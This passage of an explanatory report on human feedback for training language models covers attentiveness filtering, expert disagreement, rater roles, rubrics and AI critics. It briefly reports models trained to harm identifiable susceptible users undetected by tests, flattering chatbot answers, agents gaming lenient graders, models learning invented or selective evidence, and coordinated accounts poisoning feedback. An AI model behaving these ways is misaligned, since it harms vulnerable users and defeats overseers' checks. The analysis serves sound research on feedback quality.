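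The experiment shows what training can do if some users reward harm and the model can tell who they are. How far this applies to real products depends on how many such users there are and how easily a model can recognize them, which the experiment didn't measure. The team wrote the susceptible users' backgrounds to suggest that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, though it reports that the effect didn't depend on those exact cues. It also concedes that one of its four settings was unrealistic, and it tested no real people, partly for ethical reasons.

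### Keeping the attentive users' labels

Careless clicking is a more ordinary problem, and Cai and Li propose a way to filter it out. A platform can't check each label, because every user asks different questions and nobody knows the right answers in advance. Their solution is to show the user one answer from a stronger model and one from a weaker model. A careful user should pick the stronger model's answer more often than not, while someone who clicks at random will pick it half the time:

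P(user picks the stronger model's answer) = 1/2 + η(μ − 1/2)

Here μ is how often a fully attentive user would pick the stronger model's answer, and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 for random clicking to 1 for full attention. For one of the paper's pairs of models, a fully attentive user picks the stronger model's answer 74% of the time (μ = 0.74), and a user with an η of 0.2 picks it 55% of the time.

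The software starts with a guess about how attentiveness varies across users. It uses this guess and each user's record of choices to estimate that user's attentiveness, η, then revises the guess to fit the estimates. It repeats these two steps until the estimates barely change. The developer then ranks users by estimated attentiveness and trains only on labels from those near the top.

Cai and Li tested this with 400 simulated users who each made at most 50 choices. The table shows how often the trained model's answers beat those of the same model before training.

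| Source of prompts and mix of users | Trained on all labels | Trained on the most attentive 80% |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, two distinct types of user | 63% | 67% |
| UltraFeedback, attentiveness varies gradually | 58% | 64% |
| HelpSteer3, two distinct types of user | 67% | 73% |
| HelpSteer3, attentiveness varies gradually | 67% | 68% |

Filtering helped in all four cases, by 1 to 6 percentage points. It didn't help when both answers came from the same model, because every user then picks each side half the time. The developer therefore has to give users some deliberately weaker answers, which is a drawback of this supposedly free feedback.

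Reliable filtering also takes many choices per user. Suppose μ is again 0.74, and η is 0.98 for attentive users and 0.2 for careless ones. Keeping everyone who picked the stronger model at least 32 times out of 50 would retain about 95% of the attentive users and 12% of the careless ones. With only ten choices each and a cutoff of seven, the filter would retain about 74% of the attentive users and 26% of the careless ones. Most people see a pair of answers only occasionally, so many would never make enough choices to be filtered reliably.

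### Is the stronger model's answer the better one?

The method works even if attentive users sometimes prefer the weaker model's answer, as they do in about a quarter of cases when μ is 0.74. But the main version assumes that all attentive users prefer the stronger model equally often, when in practice some prefer it more often than others.

Suppose a user who prefers short answers reads both answers carefully and picks the weaker model's 60% of the time because it writes less. The formula would need an η of about −0.4 to fit these choices. Since η can't be negative, the software treats this careful user as if they were choosing at random, and the developer discards their labels. The remaining data would look more consistent, but partly because it excludes people with unusual preferences.

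Cai and Li recognise part of this problem. An attentive user for whom μ is 0.6 and a careless one for whom μ is 1 can have identical records. They suggest grouping users by subject, so that mathematicians have one μ and chemists another. This helps if the weaker model is good at chemistry, but two chemists can still want different kinds of answer.

The simulation couldn't reveal the problem, because a single reward model made all the attentive users' choices. The same model also judged the final results. The gains therefore show that the method removes random clicks, but we can't infer much from them about how it would treat real differences in taste.

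Someone also has to decide which model is stronger. If OpenAI had used this method in April 2025 with its new version of GPT-4o as the stronger model, users who liked the flattering answers would have counted as attentive, and the filter would have kept their labels. Cai and Li suggest that engineers or language experts label a few dozen examples to estimate μ, in which case the experts' preferences determine which users' labels the developer keeps.

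### Users who want to do harm

Some users may give misleading feedback on purpose. Williams and colleagues list this among the reasons why feedback can reward harmful behaviour. They didn't simulate it, so their experiment doesn't show how many malicious users it would take to have that effect.

A few coordinated accounts might be enough to skew user feedback on a rare subject. If 2,000 people ask about the subject in a month and 1% of them leave feedback, the developer has 20 reactions. Thirty such accounts could outnumber them, even if the product has hundreds of millions of users. Paid annotation is harder to attack this way because the developer chooses who labels what.

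Filtering for attentiveness offers little protection because it assesses users rather than individual labels, and an attack may involve only a few of a user's labels. Suppose an attacker makes 50 choices, answering honestly in 45 and picking the more harmful answer in the other five, regardless of which model wrote it. If an honest user picks the stronger model 74% of the time (μ = 0.74), the attacker picks it about 36 times, compared with 37 for an honest user, and easily passes the filter.

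Williams and colleagues also suggest that users could, on purpose or by accident, train a model to behave harmfully only towards people with their own profile. This could happen through the chatbot's memory of past conversations, for example. Tests with ordinary prompts would probably miss this behaviour, as they missed the behaviour aimed at the susceptible 2%.

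## Do experts agree enough to serve as the standard?

Developers who hire experts usually treat the experts' judgments as the correct answers and use them to test cheaper labellers and LLM judges. This works only if the choice of expert makes little difference. In MultiPref, the two experts assigned to each comparison gave different labels 50.1% of the time.

### Agreement beyond chance

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, had professionals compare work by AI models with work by a human expert in the same occupation. The tasks in this OpenAI benchmark cover 44 occupations and take a professional seven hours on average. Three graders judged each piece of AI work without knowing who had made it, and a comparison took over an hour on average. The team measured agreement between two graders as

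agreement = average of 1 − |H₁ − H₂|

where H is 1 if a grader prefers the AI's work, 0 if the grader prefers the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. Opposite winners therefore score 0, and a winner against a tie scores a half. On 208 of the 220 public tasks, agreement averaged 70.8%.

Two graders choosing at random would agree in 50% of cases, and chance agreement is higher when one side usually wins. If each grader picks the human's work 90% of the time without looking at the work, they agree in 82% of cases. This may partly explain why agreement was highest for the weakest models, whose work rarely won.

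Krippendorff's alpha corrects for chance by comparing the disagreement that occurred with the disagreement that random marking would produce:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Perfect agreement gives 1, chance-level agreement gives 0, and a negative value means that raters disagree more than they would by chance. Researchers often want at least 0.67 before they rely on the data.

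Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, report a high α. The study used 90 simulated conversations between a chatbot and users, some of whom were at risk of suicide. Three of six clinicians independently graded each conversation on five aspects of safety. Any two of them gave different grades 17% of the time, compared with 72% expected from random grading with the same mix of grades, so α was about 0.77. However, the most common disagreement was between "Best Practice" and "High Potential for Harm", and this version of α gives all disagreements equal weight.

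### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) found far less agreement. Three psychiatrists rated 360 AI replies to invented mental-health messages on eight five-point scales with written descriptions.

The main measure was the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the replies. The rest comes from differences between raters and from random error. By convention, an ICC below 0.40 is poor and one of 0.75 or more is excellent.

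| Scale | ICC, one psychiatrist | ICC, average of three | α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 | −0.203 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 | −0.014 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 | 0.067 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 0.209 |
| All eight scales pooled | 0.269 | 0.525 | 0.147 |

If one rater has an ICC of r, the average of k raters has an ICC of kr / [1 + (k − 1)r]. By this formula, the average of nine psychiatrists' ratings would exceed 0.75 on the pooled scales, but the boundaries scale would need 32 psychiatrists. A developer could buy that many ratings but would get a precise average of conflicting opinions.

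The boundaries scale measures how clearly a reply explains an AI's limits. One psychiatrist gave 92% of the replies a 2, while another gave a mix of 3s, 4s and 5s. The negative α mainly reflects this difference in strictness, since the ICC would also be negative if the psychiatrists had ranked the replies in opposite orders.

Asking experts which of two replies is better would remove the effect of one expert being consistently stricter than another. It might not help much here, because the strict psychiatrist barely distinguished between the replies. The paper also gives contradictory descriptions of whether a high score on its harm scales means more harm or less, so it is unclear whether this psychiatrist saw more danger in the replies or less.

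The psychiatrists disagreed most about replies that risked reinforcing hallucinations or suicidal thoughts. Their ratings of these replies were about 0.60 points from their average, compared with 0.46 for replies about ADHD. The difference is modest, but it means the labels were least reliable where a mistake could do the most harm.

### Why experts disagree

The same raters can agree much more on one question than on another. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated emotional-support replies. Their weighted kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.80 for how much a reply soothed the user but 0.40 for how much it endorsed the user's view. The four raters in *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) reached an α of 0.76 on the main scale, the stage of recognition a chatbot had reached, but only 0.17 on whether to flag a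 referral.

Unclear instructions explain some disagreement, but graders in GDPval rated 89% of the tasks as well specified. Complete disagreement on the rest would account for only 11 of the 29 percentage points of disagreement. Coyne points to a less obvious ambiguity. A labeller deciding whether an answer is "harmless" may not know whether to apply the company's policy, the community's standards or their own.

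Experts also use criteria that the instructions don't mention. In interviews, the strict psychiatrist said a reply earned a high mark for boundaries only if it reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. The most lenient one was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

Experts' later written accounts may not capture such criteria. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, studied nine experts in language technology and IT who had scored business proposals. The team edited a small language model (8 billion parameters) to imitate each expert and tested it on 438 proposals. Adding the expert's own account of their criteria made the imitation less accurate for seven of the nine. The experts may have relied on knowledge they couldn't put into words, or invented tidy reasons later. The model may also have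 been too small to use the accounts well.

Experts' standards can also shift over time. When Lin and colleagues' experts rescored some proposals about three months later, only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, while 37.5% rose by a point and 25% fell by a point. The paper doesn't report the number of scores, but there may have been as few as eight, since all three percentages are multiples of one eighth.

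There is little evidence about drift within a single session. Bentley and colleagues checked for drift between batches and found an α of 0.81 for the first 30 conversations and 0.77 for all 90. But they gave the clinicians feedback between batches, and each batch tested a different chatbot.

Experts from different schools of thought can reach different verdicts even when they all understand the task. In Jafari and colleagues' study, one psychiatrist first asked whether a reply could hurt someone. Another cared most about whether the person would seek help, and considered a safe but cold reply a failure. A third, who rated strictly, emphasised cultural context. All three positions are defensible, but the study had only one psychiatrist for each, so it can't separate the influence of a school of thought from personal habit.

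Some work is hard to check. GDPval tasks come with up to 17 reference files, and the graders spent far less time on each comparison than a professional would need to do the task. Patwardhan and colleagues also found that work by better models was harder to tell from human work. If that pattern has continued, experts probably agree less about the output of today's models than they did about that of 2025's models.

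### What training and discussion changed

Discussion increased agreement among researchers in OpenAI's summarisation project, which gave its labellers paid training. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) reports that the researchers agreed with each other on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest. After they talked the comparisons over, agreement rose to around 95%. Taking the majority vote of three labellers helped much less, raising agreement from 72% to 77%.

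A person who has missed a detail in a summary will often change their mind when someone points to the sentence. Differences of principle are harder to settle. The psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study still disagreed after a 90-minute session in which they practised marking and discussed their marks. The session may have helped somewhat, but nobody measured their agreement beforehand. The researchers doubt that more discussion would be worthwhile, because one psychiatrist would have to give up a reasonable position and the resulting agreement might only be conformity.

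Bentley and colleagues' clinicians also had training and a form that broke the rubric into 30 specific items. The rubric settles the question that divided the psychiatrists by giving a chatbot that fails to remind the user that it is an AI the grade "Suboptimal but Low Potential for Harm". The clinicians only had to notice whether the reminder was there. Their agreement shows that clinicians can apply the rule consistently, but not that they think it is right, because a clinician who thinks the rule is wrong would give the same grade.

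*VERA-MH* (2026), a paper on the same rubric, attributes part of the agreement between clinicians and LLM judges to narrower questions and a fixed order of decisions. That is plausible, but Bentley and colleagues had no comparison group working without the rubric. All the clinicians worked for Spring Health, the company behind the rubric, and may already have shared its approach.

### What a split vote can tell a developer

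GDPval's 71% agreement could have two very different explanations. Ignoring ties, graders would agree about that often if every comparison had a right answer and each grader independently found it 82% of the time. The majority of three graders would then be right 92% of the time, which is good enough for most purposes. Graders would also agree about 71% of the time if 82% of the profession held one view on each comparison and 18% held another, but then the majority would show only which view was more common.

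Even when there is a right answer, a split vote can show that two options are close in quality, as the novices' mistakes did in the earlier cost example. Gooding and Mansoor tested whether a reward model benefits from such contested comparisons. They drew four sets of 2,000 comparisons from the summarisation project's data, using only comparisons that several people had labelled. One set had the highest agreement, one had the lowest, one covered the range of agreement in the full data, and one was random. They trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on each set and tested it on 1,267 other comparisons.

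The model trained on comparisons with a range of agreement levels was the most accurate. The model trained on a random set, which had a similar mix, came close. The model trained on low-agreement comparisons was clearly the worst, so such comparisons are useful only alongside clearer ones. But the test comparisons were also a random sample, which favours training sets with a similar mix.

The researchers also compared the reward models' scores with expert ratings of news summaries, using a rank correlation in which 1 means the same order:

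| Training set | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Range of agreement | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |

The model trained on high-agreement labels was best at judging whether a summary was faithful to its source, so a developer who mainly wants to prevent factual errors might still prefer those labels. The model trained on the random set did reasonably well on everything, and a random set requires no sorting, which is a good argument against routinely discarding contested labels.

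Disagreement between schools of thought needs different treatment. If one psychiatrist gives a reply a 4 and another gives it a 2, the average is a 3, which neither would give. Jafari and colleagues recommend asking experts to state their approach before they start rating, and storing it with their ratings. The developer can then see that the reply satisfies experts who accept a referral but not those who insist on a reminder. The researchers also suggest that when experts disagree heavily, a deployed system should be more cautious or bring in a human reviewer.

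### Three jobs for a rater

A developer who stores both marks still has to decide which one to train on, and that depends on the rater's role. Coyne argues that raters can extend the designers' judgement, supply evidence, or hold authority. When raters hold authority, their decision counts because of whom they represent. A random, representative group could act as a small legislature if the developer agreed to be bound by its decisions.

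Each role calls for different people. Coyne's examples include the questions of whether a medication dose is correct and whether a chatbot should take a stance on who won the 2020 US election or refuse to answer. The table shows whom a developer might hire in each case.

| Role of the raters | Medication dose | 2020 election |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' judgement | People who apply the company's medical guidelines as its staff would | People who apply the company's election policy as its staff would |
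| Supply evidence about a fact | Pharmacists | Specialists in US elections |
| Hold authority to decide | A random sample of the public | A random sample of the public |

Coyne recommends relying on evidence for the question about the dose. The designers have no special knowledge of pharmacology, and a public vote would not make a dangerous dose safe. Coyne recommends relying on authority for the question about the election. Joe Biden's win is a fact, but whether a chatbot used by millions should take a position on a political controversy is a question of legitimacy.

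The election example is open to challenge, because a public vote for refusal would deny users a true answer to a factual question. Specialists can establish who won, and the public can decide whether the chatbot should discuss it. This fits Coyne's general advice to divide labelling into separate questions and choose raters for each. The psychiatrists' dispute can be divided in a similar way. Researchers could test whether reminding people that a chatbot is not a professional drives them away, but no experiment can determine how many people it is acceptable to drive away.

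What agreement means also depends on the role people are hired for. Low agreement among pharmacists about a dose suggests that some of them are wrong, but in a representative sample it may just reflect a divided public. A developer who removed the dissenters from that sample would lose the range of views it was hired to provide.

### The public's claim on questions of value

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) attempts to collect feedback from such a public. It contains ratings by 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers from many countries, including samples that match the census in the UK and the US. The project focused on value-laden and controversial subjects and gave participants no guidelines about what makes a good answer. Each rating is linked to a profile of the person who gave it, so developers can see who disagrees with whom.

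The argument for asking these people is that knowing the facts doesn't resolve questions of value. A psychiatrist may know better than anyone how a reply is likely to affect a patient, but that doesn't settle how to weigh the patient's independence against their safety, and the patient has to live with the result. Jafari and colleagues observe that patients, carers and community health workers may have different ideas about how an AI should behave. Relying only on clinicians lets one profession choose between those ideas.

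One reply, from Coyne, is that deferring to raters gives a company an excuse when its model causes harm, and that it may be better for the developer to stay responsible. Developers also have a legitimate interest in how their product responds, at least in matters of style. And a company can claim to follow the public while keeping control, because it writes the questions and decides how to combine the answers.

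In a representative sample of 1,500 raters, a group that makes up 1% of the population would have about 15 members, who could all be outvoted even on a question that mainly affects their group. Coyne considers a diverse pool more useful than a proportional one for finding out who might be harmed. Census samples from two countries also can't represent users elsewhere.

These are good reasons not to let a sample of the public decide everything, but they don't give experts a better claim to decide questions of value. The accountability problem seems manageable, since a company can adopt the public's decision and still answer for the consequences, as a hospital does when it leaves decisions to an ethics committee. Representing minorities fairly is harder, because somebody has to decide which groups need extra weight, which is also a question of value.

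## How can expert and non-expert time be combined?

A pharmacist can check the dose in a medical answer, and a crowdworker can say whether the explanation is clear. To use both, a developer has to decide who judges what and how much weight each judgement gets. Some methods also get more from the expert's time by reusing the expert's work or by helping other people do part of the expert's job.

### Matching questions to teachers

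Daniels-Koch and Freedman simulated four teachers, each reliable about a different part of a task. In the standard training, a randomly chosen teacher answered each comparison. In the alternative, the software always asked the teacher with the highest β for that comparison. The table shows the mean and standard deviation of the agents' final reward on two tasks, over five runs.

| Who answered, and what the software asked | Balancing a pole on a cart | Walking |
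|---|---|---|
| Random teacher | 396 ± 338 | 259 ± 186 |
| Most reliable teacher | 756 ± 334 | 890 ± 95 |
| Most reliable teacher, similar clips | 580 ± 262 | 950 ± 21 |
| Most reliable teacher, similar clips with uncertain scores | 794 ± 196 | 939 ± 71 |

Asking the right teacher clearly helped with walking. The gain in pole balancing is less certain, because the runs varied so much that the difference of 360 is only about 1.7 times its standard error.

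The last two rows deal with comparisons that no teacher is well placed to make. For example, a cardiologist and a dermatologist can each compare two answers in their own field, but neither is well placed to compare an answer about the heart with one about skin. Asking teachers to compare similar clips avoids this problem. However, very similar clips may teach the agent little, which could be why this approach hurt performance in pole balancing. The method in the last row also favours clips for which the reward model's predictions are uncertain.

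In all these tests the software knew each teacher's true β for every comparison. The researchers acknowledge that this isn't feasible with real people. The results show how valuable it could be to know who is good at what, but they don't account for what it would take to find out.

### When a question is worth its cost

Freedman and colleagues also consider when an agent should ask teachers for feedback. In an ordinary bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among several options and sees the reward each time. In their Hidden Utility Bandit, the agent sees the outcome of each choice but not its value, which it can learn only by asking teachers.

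Their example is a program that recommends conferences to a doctoral student. Each day it either recommends a conference, from which the student reads one random paper, or asks a professor which of two types of paper is more relevant. The only drawback of asking is that the student reads no paper that day.

| Conference | Application papers (worth 8) | Benchmark papers (worth 5) | Theory papers (worth 1) | Average worth |
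|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR | 80% | 0% | 20% | 6.6 |
| ICML | 20% | 80% | 0% | 5.6 |
| AAAI | 20% | 20% | 60% | 3.2 |

The program starts without the percentages or the values of the papers. Learning how the three types rank by value isn't enough. If application papers were worth 6 instead of 8, they would still rank first, but ICLR's average would drop to 5.0 and ICML's to 5.2, so the program should recommend ICML.

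Suppose the program has worked out everything except whether application papers are worth 8 or 6, and thinks both equally likely. ICLR then has the higher expected average, 5.8. If the program knew the answer, it could switch to ICML when that was better, which would raise the expected average to 5.9. Knowing the answer therefore adds 0.1 a day, but asking uses up a day of reading worth 5.8. Even if one question settled the matter, the program would need 58 days to make up the loss, so it shouldn't ask if it has only a month left.

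The team's algorithm, Active Teacher Selection, makes this kind of calculation for every possible action. It assigns a probability to each combination of paper values and conference percentages. Before each decision, it simulates many ways the coming days could go, including further questions it might ask, and takes the action with the highest expected total. It gives distant days less weight than near ones.

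The team tested the algorithm on 20 versions of the problem, with 25 runs of 1,000 days each. The algorithm earned more than methods that explored at random for the first 50, 100 or 200 days and then stuck with the conference that seemed best. When it could choose when to ask but got a random professor, it earned less and usually failed to identify the best conference.

However, the test used odd values of β for its three professors: 0, 0.01 and 50. The professor with a β of 50 almost never errs, and so gives the same answers whether application papers are worth 8 or 6. In principle, the middle professor's mistakes reveal the difference, for the reason given in the section on cost. But this professor prefers application papers to benchmark papers 50.75% of the time if application papers are worth 8 and 50.25% if they are worth 6, and it would take about 40,000 answers to tell those rates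 apart. The algorithm's advantage probably came mostly from the reliable professor's answers and from good timing. The methods it beat were also at a disadvantage because they based their estimates on the middle professor. A professor with a β of 1 would have made a better test, because the two rates would be 95% and 73%.

In a second application, the "teachers" were COVID-19 tests in a simulated vaccine trial. Vaccinating people at random without testing anyone scored slightly higher than Active Teacher Selection, probably because it avoided the cost of testing. But it did not identify the best vaccine, which matters if the developer will use that knowledge after the trial.

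### Sending single items to people or models

Language models can label far more data than people can, so a developer may want to reserve human labeling for the items where it makes the most difference. The MultiPref dataset was built to study this division of labor. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) applied a version of it to 40 million comparisons from public datasets.

People first checked a small set of comparisons, and language models labelled others. The team trained a reward model on the models' labels and tested it on the human ones. For each human-checked comparison, the software then looked for similar unchecked ones, taking more of them where the reward model had done badly. If p is the probability that the reward model gave to the answer people preferred, the number of new comparisons was

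k = 8 if p ≤ 0.5, otherwise 8 × (1 − p), rounded up

A correct prediction led to one new comparison if it was confident, with a p of 0.9, and four if it was hesitant, with a p of 0.6. A wrong prediction led to eight. Several language models voted on the label for each new comparison, using similar human-checked comparisons in the prompt as examples. The team repeated the process eight times and collected about a million comparisons.

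Software processed the remaining tens of millions of comparisons without any human work. It kept an existing label if the best reward model from the first stage assigned high confidence to it. In all, 26 million comparisons were kept.

A 1.7-billion-parameter reward model trained on the result averaged 75.2 across seven benchmarks. The best earlier open model in the comparison had 70 billion parameters and averaged 73.8. Some of the gain may come from the newer language models that the team started from, but the paper reports that removing parts of the process in tests confirmed the value of the human labels.

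Keeping only the labels that a reward model agrees with works well against random error. If the labels and the reward model are each right 80% of the time and err independently, they are right in 94% of the cases where they agree. If each is still right 80% of the time overall, but a tenth of the comparisons mislead both, they are right in only 86% of the cases where they agree, and the misleading comparisons make up 12% of the remaining data. To find such errors, a developer has to show experts some comparisons where the label and the reward model agree.

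People can also correct suspicious labels directly. Suppose a language model produces 100,000 labels and 10,000 are wrong. If half the errors are among the 10,000 labels that a reward model scores as least plausible, an expert who checks those will find that half are wrong, compared with one in ten when checking at random. Correcting them halves the number of errors, but leaves the 5,000 errors that the reward model scored as more plausible.

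### Learning whom to trust

Software can estimate how reliable each annotator is from the labels themselves, much as it can for demonstrators or for a product's users. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, do this for preference labels even if no two people judge the same pair. Their model of person k is

P(person k prefers i to j) = 1 / {1 + exp[−αₖ(Rᵢ − Rⱼ)]}

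R is the reward model's score, and αₖ is the weight the software gives to person k's labels. αₖ plays the role of β in the usual choice formula, but it can be negative. A person with an α near 0 has almost no influence. If α is negative, the software reverses the person's labels, which makes sense for someone who misread the instructions and always marked the worse option.

Training starts with every score at zero and equal trust in everyone, so the first update is in effect a vote. After that, trust rises for people who agree with the scores, drifts towards zero for people who guess, and becomes negative for people who consistently disagree. The scores and the trust values keep adjusting to each other.

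In one test, a simulated robot arm had to sweep an object into a target area. Three simulated annotators were reliable, and the fourth tended to prefer the worse option. The trained agent succeeded about 85% of the time, compared with 100% for an agent trained on the true reward. A method that filters out suspicious labels without considering who gave them achieved about half that success rate, and giving all labels equal weight led to almost no successes. The differences were much smaller when the fourth annotator guessed instead.

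The method needs reliable annotators to outnumber those who prefer worse options. Reversing the sign of every score and every trust value leaves all the probabilities in the formula unchanged, so the labels fit both versions equally well, and the initial vote determines which one the method learns. In simulations with ten annotators, the scores came out the right way round about 99% of the time when reliable annotators outnumbered the others. When they were outnumbered, the scores came out reversed.

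This is a serious problem for anyone who hires experts to correct the crowd's mistakes. As with the skill estimates for demonstrators, people who share a misconception can gain more trust than the one person who disagrees with them. If three laypeople shared misconceptions on most medical questions, the software could even reverse a pharmacist's correct labels. The method also gives each person a single trust value for all questions.

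Hosseini and colleagues suggest using outside information to settle which side is right. Experts can provide this information as test questions with known answers. If a test has 20 questions and a pass mark of 16, someone who is right 90% of the time passes in 96% of cases, and someone who is right 60% of the time passes in 5%. The expert answers the questions once, and the developer can use them to test every crowdworker, at least until the answers spread among the workers.

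### Crowds with more than one standard

A low trust value might also mean that someone applies different criteria. *PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward model with four scoring modules, which the paper calls "experts" although they are not people. One module might reward a stable gait and another speed. For each clip, a small network sets how much each module counts towards the final score.

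The team used real labels from 100 crowdworkers to train agents on six sets of simulated running, walking and hopping data. The agents scored 84.3 on average, compared with 77.4 when the same reward model had a single module. On five robot-arm tasks with labels from ten people, the average success rate was 74.6% with four modules and 73.4% with one, a difference well within the variation between runs.

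When the number of labels stayed the same but the number of annotators grew from 10 to 100, the single-module model got much worse, while the four-module model hardly changed. Spreading the same work over more people may therefore produce a worse reward model unless the model can represent their different criteria.

But the software has no information about who gave each label, so it can't give a pharmacist's labels more weight than a layperson's. It also still combines the modules into one score without anyone having decided whose criteria should count.

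Mixed criteria may also explain a disappointing result in Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*. They studied how to choose the most informative questions for a human judge. The software keeps a range of candidate reward models and calculates

expected information = H(answer) − average of H(answer | candidate)

H is again uncertainty in bits. If one candidate gives option A a 95% chance of winning and another gives it 5%, the answer is very uncertain overall but nearly certain under each candidate, so asking should provide about 0.71 bits of information. If both candidates give A a 50% chance, the answer is just as uncertain overall, but asking provides no information.

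On simulated labels, choosing questions this way was significantly better than choosing at random for three of the five methods tested. On labels from real crowdworkers, it didn't do better than random choice for any of the five, and none of the methods predicted people's preferences well.

Zhou and Biyik suspect that the crowd's preferences were too varied for methods designed for a single annotator. Suppose the two candidates disagree because one favors speed and the other favors smoothness. If half the crowd wants speed and half wants smoothness, the answer mainly shows which kind of person happened to get the question. The software still calculates an expected gain of 0.71 bits of information, and it may keep choosing the questions that divide the crowd most. The researchers didn't test this explanation, and careless answers could have had a similar effect.

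Each run also used only 60 chosen questions, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit with more labels. Still, it's a good reason to try random questions first when the labels come from a crowd. Careful selection is more promising when one expert does the labeling, because an expert's answers should be more consistent and their time costs more.

### Rubrics that experts write once

A rubric saves expert time because the developer can reuse it, as in the earlier $700 example. For OpenAI's HealthBench, a 2025 medical benchmark, physicians wrote criteria worth positive or negative points, and a language model checks each answer against them.

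A short rubric for a parent whose child has swallowed unknown tablets might look like this:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Tells the parent to contact poison control or emergency services now | +10 |
| Tells the parent to keep the packaging | +4 |
| Lists symptoms that need an ambulance | +4 |
| Recommends making the child vomit | −8 |

An answer that meets the first two criteria but also recommends vomiting gets 6 of a possible 18 points, or 33%. The physician has to decide in advance how to weigh harm against good advice, and other physicians can dispute the points assigned to a particular criterion instead of an overall verdict.

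The grader also answers specific questions, like the LLM judge in the study of empathic conversations, instead of deciding which answer is better. But a model may not be able to apply every rubric. "Mentions poison control" is easy to check, while checking "gives an appropriate dose" requires much of the knowledge that the rubric was supposed to provide.

Grading errors matter more in training than in testing. Suppose the grader wrongly passes 5% of bad answers. In a test, this barely affects the average score. In training, the agent may try the same prompt 64 times. If all 64 answers are bad and the grader's errors are independent, there is a 96% chance that at least one passes. Training then reinforces whatever made that answer pass, as it did with the two simple tests in Wen and colleagues' programming experiment.

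An agent can also do what the rubric rewards and still get worse. If many rubrics give points for recommending emergency care and few deduct them for causing needless alarm, the agent may start sending people with colds to hospital. A physician can add a criterion that penalizes needless alarm, but only after noticing the problem in the trained agent's answers. The developer therefore has to reserve some of the physicians' time for revising rubrics, and needs a separate test that the agent hasn't trained on.

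### Helping non-experts judge

Another option is to give non-experts enough help to do some of an expert's work. In 2021 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a way to test how far this can go. Researchers pick a subject, such as medicine, in which a model may know more than laypeople but experts can still check its answers. Laypeople then train the model with any tools and help the researchers can devise, except help from experts. Experts judge the model only at the end. If they find it as good as a model trained with experts' help, the tools and help have made up for the missing expertise.

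Liu and colleagues' annotators had assistance of this kind. They had to check factual claims with a search engine and have a language model run any code they were judging. They could also consult general or specialised language models, but were not allowed to leave the decision entirely to a model. The team reports that its detailed instructions contributed to the quality of the data. However, the benchmarks measured the finished reward model, not whether an assisted annotator can judge as well as a specialist.

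A language model can also write a critique of an answer for the annotator to check. This helps most when the critique replaces a hard question with an easier one. For example, a layperson may not know whether a dose of paracetamol is safe but can check whether it exceeds the maximum on the package leaflet.

Suppose half the answers in a set are faulty. A layperson working alone rejects 20% of the faulty answers and 10% of the sound ones. A critic objects to 70% of the faulty answers and 30% of the sound ones.

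| How the layperson judges | Faulty answers rejected | Sound answers rejected | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without help | 20% | 10% | 55% |
| Believes every objection | 70% | 30% | 70% |
| Accepts 80% of valid objections and 20% of false ones | 56% | 6% | 75% |
| Accepts 80% of all objections | 56% | 24% | 66% |

In the last row, the critic's false objections are as convincing as its valid ones, so the layperson would do better to believe everything the critic writes. Training a critic to persuade people could easily cause this. Rewarding it only for objections that an expert confirms would be safer, and the expert's time would improve the work of every annotator who uses the critic.

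In a debate, two models argue for opposing answers and a human judge decides which is right. The hope is that a false claim is harder to defend when the opponent can point out what is wrong with it. An opponent could expose the kind of invented or selective evidence that Wen and colleagues' models learned to use. But the judge must still tell a good rebuttal from a bad one. If the dispute depends on how two drugs interact, and the judge can't check what either side claims, more rounds of argument may only favor the more persuasive model.

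Assistance isn't only for laypeople. Software that looks up references can catch the fabricated one that a hurried pharmacist overlooks.

### A $100,000 budget for a medical assistant

Suppose a developer has $100,000 to spend on human feedback for a chatbot that answers the public's medical questions. A physician costs $200 an hour, including the intermediary's share, and a usable comparison by a crowdworker costs $1.50. The developer pays for computing separately. The chatbot already writes reasonable answers to common questions, and the main concern is advice that could hurt someone. One sensible division would be:

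| Who | Work | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | Write and review 40 rubrics, at five hours each | $40,000 |
| Physicians | Judge 200 test answers, with three physicians spending 15 minutes on each | $30,000 |
| Physicians | Check 300 answers from training, at ten minutes each | $10,000 |
| Crowdworkers | Compare 10,000 pairs of answers for clarity and tone | $15,000 |
| Users | Answer a short questionnaire a week after their conversation | $5,000 |

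The $5,000 for users pays for building the questionnaire and analysing the replies. In it, users say whether the chatbot answered their question and what they did next. The developer uses the replies to choose subjects for the rubrics, and adds some rare but dangerous ones. Users' ratings don't count as evidence that an answer was medically correct.

Crowdworkers see only pairs of answers in which neither has failed a rubric, and they are asked to choose the one that is easier to understand. Each pair gets a single label, since it is easy to generate another pair to label instead. The reward model trained on these labels should have less weight than the rubrics, or the chatbot may learn to leave out warnings that make an answer harder to read.

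Of the 300 answers from training, 200 have conflicting signals. For example, an answer may have passed its rubric but been flagged by another language model. The other 100 are a random sample of answers that nobody questioned. If 2% of such answers contain an error that everyone missed, the sample has an 87% chance of including at least one. The physicians can then revise the rubrics.

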